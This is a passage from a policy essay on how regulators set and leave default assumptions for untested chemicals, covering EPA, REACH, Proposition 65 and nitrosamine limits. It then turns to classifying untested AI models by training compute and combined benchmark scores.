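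The committee recommended that EPA leave a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning that its plausibility clearly exceeds the default's. It compared this standard to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and to the statistical custom of rejecting a hypothesis only when results as extreme as those observed would be rare if it were true. Unlike Finkel's test, the standard is the same whether the alternative makes the risk look higher or lower. But if the two are equally plausible, the default stays in place, which usually favours caution because most of the defaults are cautious.

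A general standard doesn't tell a company which experiments to run, so the committee also wanted specific criteria for each default. EPA had already written some. Certain chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats by making a protein called alpha-2u-globulin build up in the kidney. People don't make this protein in significant amounts, so such tumours may say nothing about human risk. To have EPA disregard them, a company must show three things:

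1. The chemical increases the number and size of protein droplets in the kidney cells of male rats.
2. The protein in the droplets is alpha-2u-globulin.
3. The kidneys show the other damage that typically goes with this process.

It must then show that the process accounts for most of the tumours, which requires cancer studies in female rats and in mice as well.

EPA's criteria for thyroid tumours were vaguer. EPA listed eight kinds of evidence and required the first five, but at one point it asked for "enough information" without saying how much was enough. It had argued that nobody could write step-by-step criteria for every case. The committee agreed that a checklist wouldn't work, but thought the lack of a clear standard made decisions look arbitrary and weakened the incentive to do research.

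The committee also asked EPA to calculate how much each departure from a default changes the estimated risk. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) reports that decision analysts dislike defaults because they contain hidden judgements by scientists who don't make the final decision. Showing officials the estimate with and without the default would partly answer this objection, because they could see how much those judgements affect the result.

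### The default for untested chemicals

The committee was especially worried about what it called missing defaults, assumptions that EPA made without writing them down. One was that a chemical nobody had studied posed no risk worth regulating. The National Academy of Sciences found this assumption in EPA's programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste, with a few exceptions such as chemicals resembling dioxin.

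EPA's procedures in effect assumed that untested chemicals were safe, although EPA had never decided that they were. If there was too little evidence to judge whether a chemical caused cancer, staff calculated no cancer risk for it, so it added nothing to the total. For other kinds of harm, EPA didn't let the product of its uncertainty factors exceed 3,000. It set no safe dose for a chemical with gaps in more than four of the areas that the factors cover, so a chemical with five gaps got no limit, even though one with three could get a very strict limit.

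Suppose the soil at an old factory contains three well-studied chemicals and forty unstudied ones. The risk assessment will cover only the three, so a cleanup that removes them will appear to solve the problem. Or suppose a manufacturer switches from a solvent with a known cancer risk to one that nobody has tested. The assessed cancer risk falls to zero, even if the new solvent is worse.

The committee proposed replacing the unwritten assumption with a starting estimate that covers the full range of potencies among tested chemicals and includes some probability that the chemical is harmless. Assessors would narrow the range using the chemical's structure, then cheap short-term tests, and finally data on closely related chemicals. This resembles the threshold of toxicological concern, but it produces an estimate of risk instead of a cutoff. Both are biased towards chemicals that laboratories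 already suspected of being harmful. The committee expected the full system to take 10 to 20 years to develop. It thought the data already available were adequate for cancer and a few other effects, but not for harm to the developing brain or the immune system.

### Chloroform: keeping a default against the evidence

Chloroform forms in tap water when utilities add chlorine to kill germs. Large doses give rodents tumours. EPA has to set a goal for each such contaminant at a level that harms nobody's health, with a margin of safety, and then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. Under the straight-line default, any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so in 1994 EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform.

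An expert panel then reviewed the evidence. The International Life Sciences Institute, which PAN Europe calls an industry lobby, organised the panel under EPA's auspices, and independent scientists reviewed its work. The panel concluded that chloroform probably causes tumours by killing cells rather than by damaging DNA, so a dose too small to kill cells would cause no cancer.

In March 1998 EPA agreed. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion for cancer, with a 1,000-fold margin, and lowered it to 300 because chloroform can also harm the liver. But in December it issued a final rule that kept the goal at zero. EPA still called the science behind the threshold well founded, but said it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy, and couldn't complete that consultation before a legal deadline in November.

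Chlorine manufacturers sued. The goal wasn't enforceable in tap water, but it could raise the cost of cleaning up polluted sites. EPA had already demanded 6 parts per billion at one of them. On the day of the hearing in February 2000, EPA released a draft report in which its advisers also supported a threshold. EPA soon stopped defending the rule.

The court struck it down in March, in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2000). The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to use the best available science, and the judges took "available" to mean available at the time of the decision. Later evidence might always contradict a finding, so that possibility couldn't justify ignoring the finding now. EPA had also argued that drinking water might account for less of people's chloroform intake than it had assumed, so it might have to reserve only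 20% of the safe dose for water instead of 80%, which would have lowered the goal from 300 to 70 parts per billion. The judges replied that this doubt could support a goal of 70 instead of 300, but not a goal of zero.

The manufacturers had not challenged the straight-line default itself, and the court left it in place. Under EPA's own draft guidelines, the default no longer applied once there was enough evidence of a different mechanism, and EPA had found that there was. The judges thought a goal above zero would have been a new result under an existing policy. The written rule for leaving the default therefore helped the manufacturers win.

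The EPA's *Removal of the Maximum Contaminant Level Goal for Chloroform* (2000) withdrew the goal of zero that May, and in 2006 EPA set a goal of 70 parts per billion. The evidence was still open to dispute, as the council's committee pointed out in 2009 that EPA treated chloroform as having a threshold while acknowledging that the chemical might also damage DNA.

### An extra factor of ten for children

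Congress wrote one default into law. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires EPA to apply an extra factor of 10 when it sets pesticide limits, to protect infants and children, unless reliable data support a different factor. Multiplied by the usual factor of 100, this gives a total factor of 1,000.

EPA staff decide whether to keep the factor by weighing several kinds of evidence, including studies of harm before and after birth. Findings that favour keeping it include harm in people or in more than one species, and signs that young animals recover more slowly than adults. Other criteria are less clear. For example, EPA tends to keep the factor if the way a pesticide harms animals is relevant to people, but the council's committee wanted EPA to specify which findings would show that.

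In one count that the National Academy of Sciences cites, EPA found the full factor unnecessary for 48 of 59 pesticides. The default, which Congress made mandatory in the absence of good data, applied in full to about one in five.

Pesticide makers have to submit studies on reproduction and development, so EPA often has the data that Congress had in mind. That could explain the figure, but so could a low standard of proof. To find out which, somebody would have to check whether the studies behind the 48 decisions could have detected the harms that worry paediatricians, including subtle effects on the developing brain.

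### Nitrosamines: a default with a written exit

In July 2018, regulators in Europe and the United States began recalling valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, because a Chinese manufacturer's supply contained NDMA. NDMA is a nitrosamine, a family of chemicals that More and colleagues exclude from the threshold of toxicological concern. The usual limit of 1,500 nanograms a day for mutagenic impurities in medicines doesn't apply to it either.

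For NDMA itself, regulators had animal data, which gave a TD50 (the daily dose that causes tumours in half the animals) of about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram. At the one-in-100,000 risk that drug regulators accept, the limit is the TD50 divided by 50,000:

0.096 mg/kg ÷ 50,000 = 1.92 nanograms per kilogram

1.92 × 50 kg = 96 nanograms a day

The same calculation gives 26.5 nanograms for NDEA, a more potent relative that turned up in similar drugs.

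Companies then discovered that many drug molecules can themselves turn into nitrosamines, during manufacture or in storage. Each of these compounds is specific to one drug, and hardly any had been tested. Regulators assumed that an untested nitrosamine was about as dangerous as the most potent ones. Europe's default was 18 nanograms a day, and the United States used the NDEA figure of 26.5. For a drug taken at 500 milligrams a day, 18 nanograms means 36 parts per billion, a level that is difficult to measure and sometimes harder to achieve.

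In 2023 the European Medicines Agency and the FDA replaced the single default with five categories that depend on a compound's structure. Most nitrosamines become dangerous only after an enzyme attacks a carbon atom next to the nitroso group, which usually requires hydrogen atoms on that carbon. Assessors score a compound by counting those hydrogens, then adjust the score for features that help or hinder the reaction. For example, a bulky group that blocks the enzyme suggests a weaker carcinogen.

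| Category | Limit in Europe (nanograms a day) | Limit in the United States (nanograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest predicted potency) | 18 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 5 (lowest predicted potency) | 1,500 | 1,500 |

A company in Europe can therefore get a limit up to 83 times higher on the basis of its compound's structure alone, without testing it. This makes the scoring rules very important, and they come from the limited number of nitrosamines tested in cancer studies.

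Tests can raise a limit further. In Europe, a compound that causes no mutations in an enhanced version of the bacterial Ames test gets a limit of 1,500 nanograms a day, whatever its category. If it also causes no mutations in a well-conducted animal study, the company can treat it as an ordinary impurity, with a much higher limit. The FDA also considers test results and comparisons with similar nitrosamines that have cancer data.

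European regulators require the enhanced test because the standard one can miss nitrosamines. Bacteria lack the enzymes that make these compounds dangerous, so laboratories supply the enzymes by adding liver extract. The enhanced test uses more extract, from hamsters as well as rats. Unlike the makers of formaldehyde, a company testing a nitrosamine knows in advance which test to run, under what conditions, and what limit it will get if the compound passes.

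### Changing a default without new data

The arguments so far concern evidence on particular chemicals. Governments can also change a default for everything it covers at once, and new research had little to do with recent American examples.

President Trump's May 2025 order on the straight-line model for radiation gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission eighteen months to adopt new limits. As recently as 2021, the commission had rejected petitions to abandon the model. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* points out that Trump signed the order on the same day as three others, all aimed at quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

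The order says the commission's models lack a sound scientific basis and produce irrational results, such as requiring plants to guard against doses below natural background radiation. It also criticises the commission for trying to protect Americans from remote risks while disregarding the downsides of having less nuclear power. People who favour a threshold can also cite the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, which considers the effects of doses below about 100 millisieverts statistically indistinguishable from zero. But regulators needed a default because an effect too small to detect may still exist.

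Defenders of the order can also quote the council, which has said since 1983 that choosing a default is partly a policy decision. An elected president has a better claim than a committee of toxicologists to decide how cautious the country should be. This is a good argument for openly changing the default to accept more uncertainty in return for more electricity, but a weaker one for the order as written, which presents the change largely as a correction of bad science. McClellan and North wanted officials to be free to override cautious defaults, but also wanted them to say that they were making policy. If the claim is scientific, the council's 2009 test would require a threshold to be clearly more plausible than a straight line, and the order includes no attempt to show this.

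At EPA, the change concerned who assesses chemicals. For nearly forty years, the agency's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) had produced its main estimates of how toxic individual chemicals are. In 2026 the deputy administrator told staff in an internal memo to stop using IRIS and leave such assessments to the policy offices. EPA also proposed a rule that, according to the same essay, would weaken the methods behind its regulation of industrial chemicals. The essay cites ProPublica's reporting that the memo could open hundreds of existing protections to challenge. Chris Frey, who led EPA's research arm under President Biden, objected that decisions would now "dictate the science".

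The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, has long argued that Congress never authorised the IRIS programme, that its estimates are too cautious and that its methods are too opaque. The programme has also been slow, and its work on trichloroethylene took decades. Even the Red Book partly supports the critics. It recommended that agencies keep the science distinct from the policy, but found no clear evidence that one way of organising the work was better than another. It also advised against moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies, partly because the assessors might then respond less to what regulators needed.

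They did, however, want every assessment to state in writing why the assessors had chosen one assumption over another, and they wanted independent scientists to review the major assessments. The policy offices could meet both conditions. If they don't, the people who judge whether the evidence is good enough to leave a default will also have to write the regulation and defend its cost, and outsiders will have no good way to check their reasons.

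## Who bears the cost of missing evidence

Rules for leaving a default have no effect until somebody pays for a study. For most industrial chemicals, the manufacturer would have to pay, and it may prefer not to know the answer. Whether it pays depends largely on what it is allowed to do with the chemical before the study is done.

### When a test is worth paying for

A company gains from a test if the result is good and the regulator loosens its terms. It pays for the test either way, and it may lose sales if the result is bad. Testing is therefore worthwhile when:

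chance of a good result × gain from looser terms > cost of the test + chance of a bad result × loss from tighter terms

Suppose a company would earn $10 million from a solvent without restrictions, $4 million under strict limits, and $2 million if a study shows harm and the regulator allows only a few uses. The study costs $1 million, and the company's chemists put the chance of a good result at 70%. If the company tests the solvent, its expected earnings are 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = $6.6 million.

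| Default for the untested solvent | Profit without a test | Average profit with a test | Chance of a good result needed for testing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (unrestricted sale) | $10 million | $6.6 million | Testing never pays |
| Strict (limited uses) | $4 million | $6.6 million | Above 37.5% |
| Prohibitive (no sale) | $0 | $6.6 million | Testing always pays |

Under the lenient default, even a free study would be a bad deal, because no result could raise the profit above $10 million and a bad one would cut it to $2 million.

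The ban looks best here only because the solvent sells well. For a speciality solvent with a tenth of the profits, testing would lose the company $240,000 on average, so under a ban the company would drop the product, although it is probably harmless. Under strict limits, the company would keep earning $400,000 and never test.

A different weakness of strict limits is that a company that privately expects a bad result will keep quiet, because the first solvent would earn $4 million under the limits but only $2 million after a bad result. Wagner (2004) warns in *Commons Ignorance* that the assumed worst case must not be too optimistic, because some companies will find that their own pollution is worse. If the default let the solvent earn only $2 million, testing would be profitable whenever the chance of a good result was above 12.5%.

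Competition can also prevent a test. If five companies make the same chemical and each would gain $800,000 from looser limits, none will spend $1 million on a study that helps the other four just as much, even though together they would gain $4 million. Some laws deal with this by making companies split the cost of the study.

### Penalty defaults

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described the penalty default, a rule that gives the better-informed party terms it doesn't want, so that it will reveal what it knows to get better ones. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) retells their main example, an English case from 1854. A miller sued a shipper whose late delivery of a replacement crankshaft had left the mill idle. The court refused to award the lost profits unless the shipper had known about the miller's special circumstances. Under that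 rule, customers with a lot to lose have a reason to tell the shipper beforehand.

Karkkainen and Wagner apply penalty defaults to environmental law. Wagner proposes that regulators base their limits on worst-case predictions and relax them when a company supplies credible evidence that the harm is smaller. Karkkainen adds that a penalty default can make companies produce information as well as reveal it. This matters for untested chemicals because the manufacturer often doesn't know how harmful they are either.

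One of Karkkainen's examples is the American ban on harming the habitat of endangered species. Landowners can get a permit to build if they count the species on their land, describe the habitat and agree to a plan for protecting it. By September 2001 they had negotiated more than 360 such plans, covering 30 million acres. Some landowners in southern California thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the difference is a fine one.

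A penalty default can also change what people do without producing the evidence. American federal agencies must write a long study before any project that would significantly affect the environment. Many agencies avoid the full study by modifying the project until its effects no longer count as significant, which may well benefit the environment but leaves the study unwritten.

Laws on chemicals differ greatly in what happens when nobody tests:

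| Rule | What happens to an untested chemical | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| US law of 1976, for chemicals already in use | It stays on sale | People exposed to it |
| US law since 2016, for new chemicals | It waits for a decision by EPA | The company |
| European REACH regulation | The company may not sell it in quantity without the required data | The company |
| California's Proposition 65 | Companies must warn people about a listed chemical unless they can show that exposure is low enough | The company, but only for listed chemicals |
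| Threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) | Very small exposures are acceptable | People exposed to it, though the risk is probably low |

### The chemicals already in use

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 came close to the lenient default in the example. About 62,000 chemicals were in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could go on selling them without testing them. *Chemical Regulation* (2006), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that EPA could make a company test a chemical only after showing that existing data were insufficient and testing was necessary. EPA also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might have substantial exposure. For a chemical made in smaller amounts, EPA therefore needed evidence of a possible risk before it could order tests.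 Each rule requiring tests took 2 to 10 years to finish and could cost EPA hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The act produced very little data. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reports that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals by then and hadn't finished assessing those. By 2006, EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. A later GAO report, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, notes that a court had reversed EPA's 1989 rule on asbestos.

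Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before they began making a new chemical, but they didn't have to test it and generally didn't. EPA estimated each new chemical's toxicity from similar molecules, and acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals. Because old chemicals faced no such review, companies had a reason to keep using them.

Voluntary testing did better than the calculation above would predict. In 1998 the EPA asked companies for basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts over a million pounds a year. Companies agreed to provide it for all but a little over 200. They probably cared about their reputations and hoped to avoid stricter rules. They could also save money by submitting existing studies or computer predictions instead of running new tests.

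Since Congress reformed the act in 2016, a company can't make a new chemical until EPA has decided whether it poses a risk, so missing evidence delays the company. The company also waits when EPA is late. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, summarising a GAO report, writes that EPA typically met the 90-day limit for less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. EPA also missed all but one of the later deadlines for the first ten existing chemicals it reviewed. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) attributes the missed deadlines partly to poor workforce planning.

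The same delay therefore keeps new chemicals off the market while existing ones continue to be sold. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*, an essay that argues for much stricter regulation, cites an estimate that EPA would need 1,500 years to review the existing chemicals even if it met its deadlines. An AI law that exempted models already on the market would create a similar backlog, though models go out of use much faster than chemicals.

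### No data, no market

The European Union shifted the burden of proof to companies with its REACH regulation, which requires them to register a chemical and supply a standard set of data before selling it in quantity. Companies that sell more of a chemical must supply more data. REACH also covers chemicals that were already on the market, and the last deadline for registering those was in May 2018.

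This produced far more data than the American law. The legal news site JD Supra reports that by the end of 2023 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of full registrations, which implies there were roughly 70,000 full registrations.

*REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) screened 1,814 dossiers on chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. It checked eight kinds of information, including damage to DNA, harm to reproduction and how quickly the chemical breaks down. Only one dossier met every requirement. 58% fell short, and the screening was inconclusive for the remaining 42%, mostly because the company had substituted data on a similar chemical or argued that it didn't need a study.

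Most of the dossiers that fell short did so on only one or two of the eight subjects, often because the company had tested a somewhat different substance or hadn't followed the official test method. A later study, which Food Packaging Forum cites, found compliant registrations for 31% of high-volume chemicals. *REACH Compliance* (2020), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, looked at individual subjects instead of whole dossiers for chemicals in the 100 to 1,000 tonne range. On average, 31% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and most of the rest were too complex to judge.

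ECHA's own checks found similar problems. By the end of 2013 it had completed 1,130 checks and found 69% of the dossiers deficient, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. In 2016 it made 183 new checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). ECHA chooses many dossiers because it already suspects gaps, so these figures probably overstate how common gaps are. The German screening doesn't have this bias because it covered nearly all the high-volume dossiers.

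In practice, "no data, no market" meant that a company needed a dossier, but not necessarily a good one. Until 2019 the law required ECHA to check only 5% of registrations, and when ECHA found a gap, it usually asked the company to fill it. A company that left out a million-dollar study would probably never have to pay for it, and could keep selling in the meantime. ECHA must now check at least 20% of registrations. The consultancy CIRS reports that from 2021 to 2025 ECHA evaluated over 10,000 dossiers and demanded 6,693 further pieces of information in 1,198 decisions.

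Such demands usually work. ECHA counted 1,442 completed evaluations in roughly its first decade of checks, and 1,235 of them ended with compliant information. But the demands don't reach companies that never register. CDX's *ECHA REF-12 Results* (2025) reports that inspectors checking imported mixtures found no registration for one in three of the substances that needed one.

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, makes companies pay for testing, some of which is done on animals. To limit both the expense and the animal testing, it requires companies that register the same chemical to share their animal data and split the cost. Dodds compares this with American rules that let whoever paid for a study charge later users of the data, in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* Either arrangement helps when several companies are each waiting for another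 to do the testing.

Britain has had its own version of REACH since leaving the European Union, with transitional terms that postpone the data requirements. Most registrations still contained little data at the end of 2025, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* from HSE, the British regulator.

### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to give a "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone they expose to a chemical on the state's list of carcinogens and reproductive toxins. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue. A business can avoid the warning by showing that exposure poses no significant risk, which for carcinogens means less than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

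The burden of proof is on the business. In one case Karkkainen describes, plaintiffs sued dentists for failing to warn patients about the mercury in fillings. The plaintiffs offered no evidence of harm, but the court ruled that the dentists had to show that the fillings were harmless.

A polluter can rarely be sure that its risk estimate, or its warning to the neighbours, would satisfy a jury. Staying below an exposure limit published by the state is much safer, so companies had a reason to help the state set limits quickly, when normally they would have had a reason to delay. Wagner cites a count of 282 limits in less than five years, on a small budget by EPA's standards. A review panel said this much progress would take a hundred years at the federal pace.

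The effects on exposure are harder to measure. Manufacturers took lead out of taps, crystal glassware and the foil on wine bottles to avoid the warnings. David Roe, who helped write Proposition 65, reports that air emissions of carcinogens fell by 85% in California from 1988 to 1997, compared with 50% nationally. But other rules and changes in industry were also reducing pollution during that period.

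Proposition 65 also lets a company put up a warning sign instead of testing its product. If the sign costs $500 and hardly affects sales, a million-dollar study isn't worth paying for, even when the product is almost certainly safe. Companies therefore post a great many warnings that give people little idea of how large a risk is. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues more broadly that such laws often produce too much of the wrong kind of information. Bills modelled on Proposition 65 failed in at least five other states.

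A larger limitation is that the law covers only chemicals the state already knows to be harmful. It forces companies to find out how much of a known carcinogen is safe, but gives them no reason to find out whether an unlisted chemical causes cancer. Proposition 65 is therefore as lenient as the 1976 act toward a completely untested chemical.

### Thresholds that make testing unnecessary

Using the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) mainly requires estimating how much of a chemical people take in. Because the TTC isn't meant to produce data, it saves money and animals for testing chemicals that people encounter in larger amounts.

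A default threshold can still encourage companies to run a few cheap tests, because a compound's threshold can rise 600-fold or more if laboratory results dispel the suspicion that it damages DNA. A company can also avoid testing by reducing how much of the compound gets into food.

The thresholds depend on animal tests that somebody else paid for. If every company could rely on a threshold, nobody would produce the data needed to check whether newer kinds of chemicals are as toxic as older ones. The European rule against using the TTC in place of legally required studies limits this problem.

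### Suppressed results

Under all these schemes, a company could hide its test results. Chemical companies have made PFAS since the 1940s, so the 1976 act let the chemicals stay on sale untested. According to Legal Planet, DuPont and 3M knew of possible health problems for about fifty years while publicly calling PFAS harmless. PFAS are in the blood of an estimated 97% of Americans and in about half of the country's tap water.

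Lawsuits eventually made the companies pay, with settlements of more than $11 billion in 2023 alone. But a payment decades away does little to change a decision today. At a discount rate of 7% a year, $11 billion due in fifty years is worth about $370 million now, and less if the company thinks it may never get caught.

A strict default reduces the reward for hiding a bad result. For the solvent in the example, hiding one preserves $8 million of profit under the lenient default and $2 million under the strict one. If the default is already as strict as the terms that would follow a bad result, there is no profit in hiding it.

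A company could still run several studies and submit only the best. If a harmful chemical has a 20% chance of passing a study by luck, a company that runs three has a 49% chance of passing at least one. A duty to report every study would prevent this, especially if the regulator knows about each study before it starts. Britain's version of REACH comes close to this for tests that a company must propose in advance, because the company can't begin until HSE has issued a formal decision.

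A duty to report test results can discourage testing if the default for untested products is lenient. A company that can keep its results secret might pay $1 million to study its own product. If it must report them, the study costs it $3.4 million on average, including the sales it may lose, so it has even less reason to run the study.

Wagner recommends exact test protocols that leave companies little room to influence the outcome, and penalties for concealing health and safety information. Researchers would also have to disclose whether a sponsor could stop them from publishing. Where no protocol can be precise enough, Wagner would have the government or independent academics do the research, perhaps funded by a fee on industry. Limits on trade secrecy would also help. GAO found that about 95% of companies' notices on new chemicals contained information the companies claimed was confidential,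 and EPA couldn't afford to challenge many of the claims.

### Untested relatives

When a regulator restricts one chemical, manufacturers often look for a similar one that does the same job. Companies began phasing out the two most widely used PFAS in the early 2000s, but the family includes about 15,000 chemicals. According to Legal Planet, thousands of the others are still in use with little or no testing.

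Suppose a bad test result has cut the solvent's profit from $10 million to $2 million, and a close chemical relative would earn $9 million. If the company can sell the relative without testing it, it will switch even if it suspects that the relative is equally toxic. Tightening the limits on the original solvent makes switching more attractive.

Regulators can prevent this by applying the restrictions to the whole family until a company supplies evidence on an individual member, much as they did with nitrosamines. The untested relative would then also earn only $2 million, and a $1 million study would pay if the chance of a good result were above about 14%. But harmless relatives would face restrictions too, including some that sell too little to justify a study. Regulators and companies will also argue about what belongs to a family.

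REACH already relies heavily on similarities between chemicals, but often to the benefit of companies, which use data on one chemical to avoid testing another. If two chemicals are similar enough to excuse a company from testing one, a restriction imposed because the other proved harmful should cover both.

Legal Planet goes further and proposes regulating on the basis of simple warning signs, with particular caution about chemicals that don't break down. Laboratories can measure how quickly a chemical breaks down long before anyone knows which diseases it causes. Such a rule would have caught PFAS early, but it would also have restricted any harmless persistent chemicals.

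## Sorting unevaluated AI models into classes of concern

An assessor can assign an untested chemical to a Cramer class from its molecular structure. To sort untested AI models the same way, a regulator would need a feature that is easy to observe and predicts reasonably well what a dangerous-capability test would find. The model's structure is little help, because nobody can identify hazardous features among billions of weights the way an assessor can spot a chlorine atom in a molecule. Regulators and companies use indirect signs instead: how much computing went into training, how well the model does on general tests, and how closely it resembles a model that has already been assessed.

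### Training compute

EU law classifies models mainly by how much computing was used to train them. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and its developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Because it is hard to identify such models directly, Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is that capable. The total includes all computing meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Developers budget for computing long in advance, so they know before training ends whether they will exceed the threshold, and they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing.

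A developer can rebut the presumption by arguing, along with the notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to substantiate the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model stays in the class. The Act doesn't list the tests that would be enough, so a developer is in much the same position as the chemical companies that had to guess what EPA meant by "adequate evidence". The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the class, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

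California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. SB 53 has no procedure for rebutting a model's classification or for adding a smaller model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the definition regardless of its capabilities.

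Compute does predict capability as long as the training recipe stays the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one capability score and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the recipe. With k estimated at 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 on the same scale.

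The value of b rises every year as researchers find better methods and data. Among leading models it rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. A fixed compute threshold becomes ten times too high for the capability it was set to catch when 6^t = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

The estimate is very uncertain, because k comes from only three families of Llama models, with four models in each:

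| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a fixed line to drift tenfold |
|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | Never |
| 4-fold (Llama 2) | 20 months |
| 5-fold (first Llama) | 17 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 15 months |
| 20-fold (Llama 3.1) | 9 months |
| 50-fold (top of the range) | 7 months |

On the central estimate, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, so the EU's threshold has already drifted a long way. A capability that took 10^25 operations when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 1.5 × 10^23 now, in December 2026, which is a 65-fold drop over 28 months (6^(28/12)). What took 10^26 operations when California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 would take roughly 1.2 × 10^25 now. The questions that Cramer and colleagues wrote in 1978 have not drifted in this way, because a chlorine atom is the same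 now as it was then.

How much the drift matters depends on what the regulator is worried about. If the concern is a specific ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, a fixed compute threshold becomes more lenient every month and can become too lenient, because smaller training runs produce that ability. The same threshold can become too strict under the EU's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. As the best models improve, a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP may be well behind them, so its developer has a better case for rebutting the presumption that it meets the definition.

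The clearest evidence against the higher line came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outsiders had assumed far more. The fullest account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026, in Chinese), reports that many of the models took much less than 10^26, and that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever crossing that line in a single training run. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 line as California. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a line of 10^25 for large developers.

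Lowering the line to 10^25 would help for a while, but with a sixfold decline each year, the new line would drift as far in 15 months. A regulator could avoid this by writing the decline into the rule, for example by dividing the line by 6 every January. But estimates of the decline range from none to fiftyfold, so the schedule would need frequent correction. The Commission can change the EU's line itself through a delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology is to review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

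### Cheap tests and combined scores

General tests measure what a model can do, regardless of how much computing went into it. The simplest option is a single exam, and for years the standard one was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting results. If a regulator had set a threshold on MMLU in 2023, nearly every new model would now exceed it, and the regulator couldn't use the test to tell them apart.

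Ho and colleagues get around this by linking tests of different difficulty. Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 should score 82% and one with 1.5 should score 18%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests puts all the models on one scale, even models that were never run on the same test. Epoch AI, the research group behind much of this work, maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

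To be useful for sorting untested models, the combined score should predict something it wasn't built from. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, which are estimates by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 single tests with enough data was 62%. Some popular tests, including the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, did worse than guessing the average.

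This is encouraging, but METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the result is better evidence about a model's potential for cyberattacks or for acting on its own than about biological weapons. The prediction is also sensitive to small errors in a model's score. One extra point on the scale multiplies the predicted time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40, so an error of 0.2 would roughly double or halve it.

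A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis by Burnham, which Ho and colleagues cite, used essentially the same data and found a second dimension. Burnham called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with equal overall scores could differ in the same way on virology.

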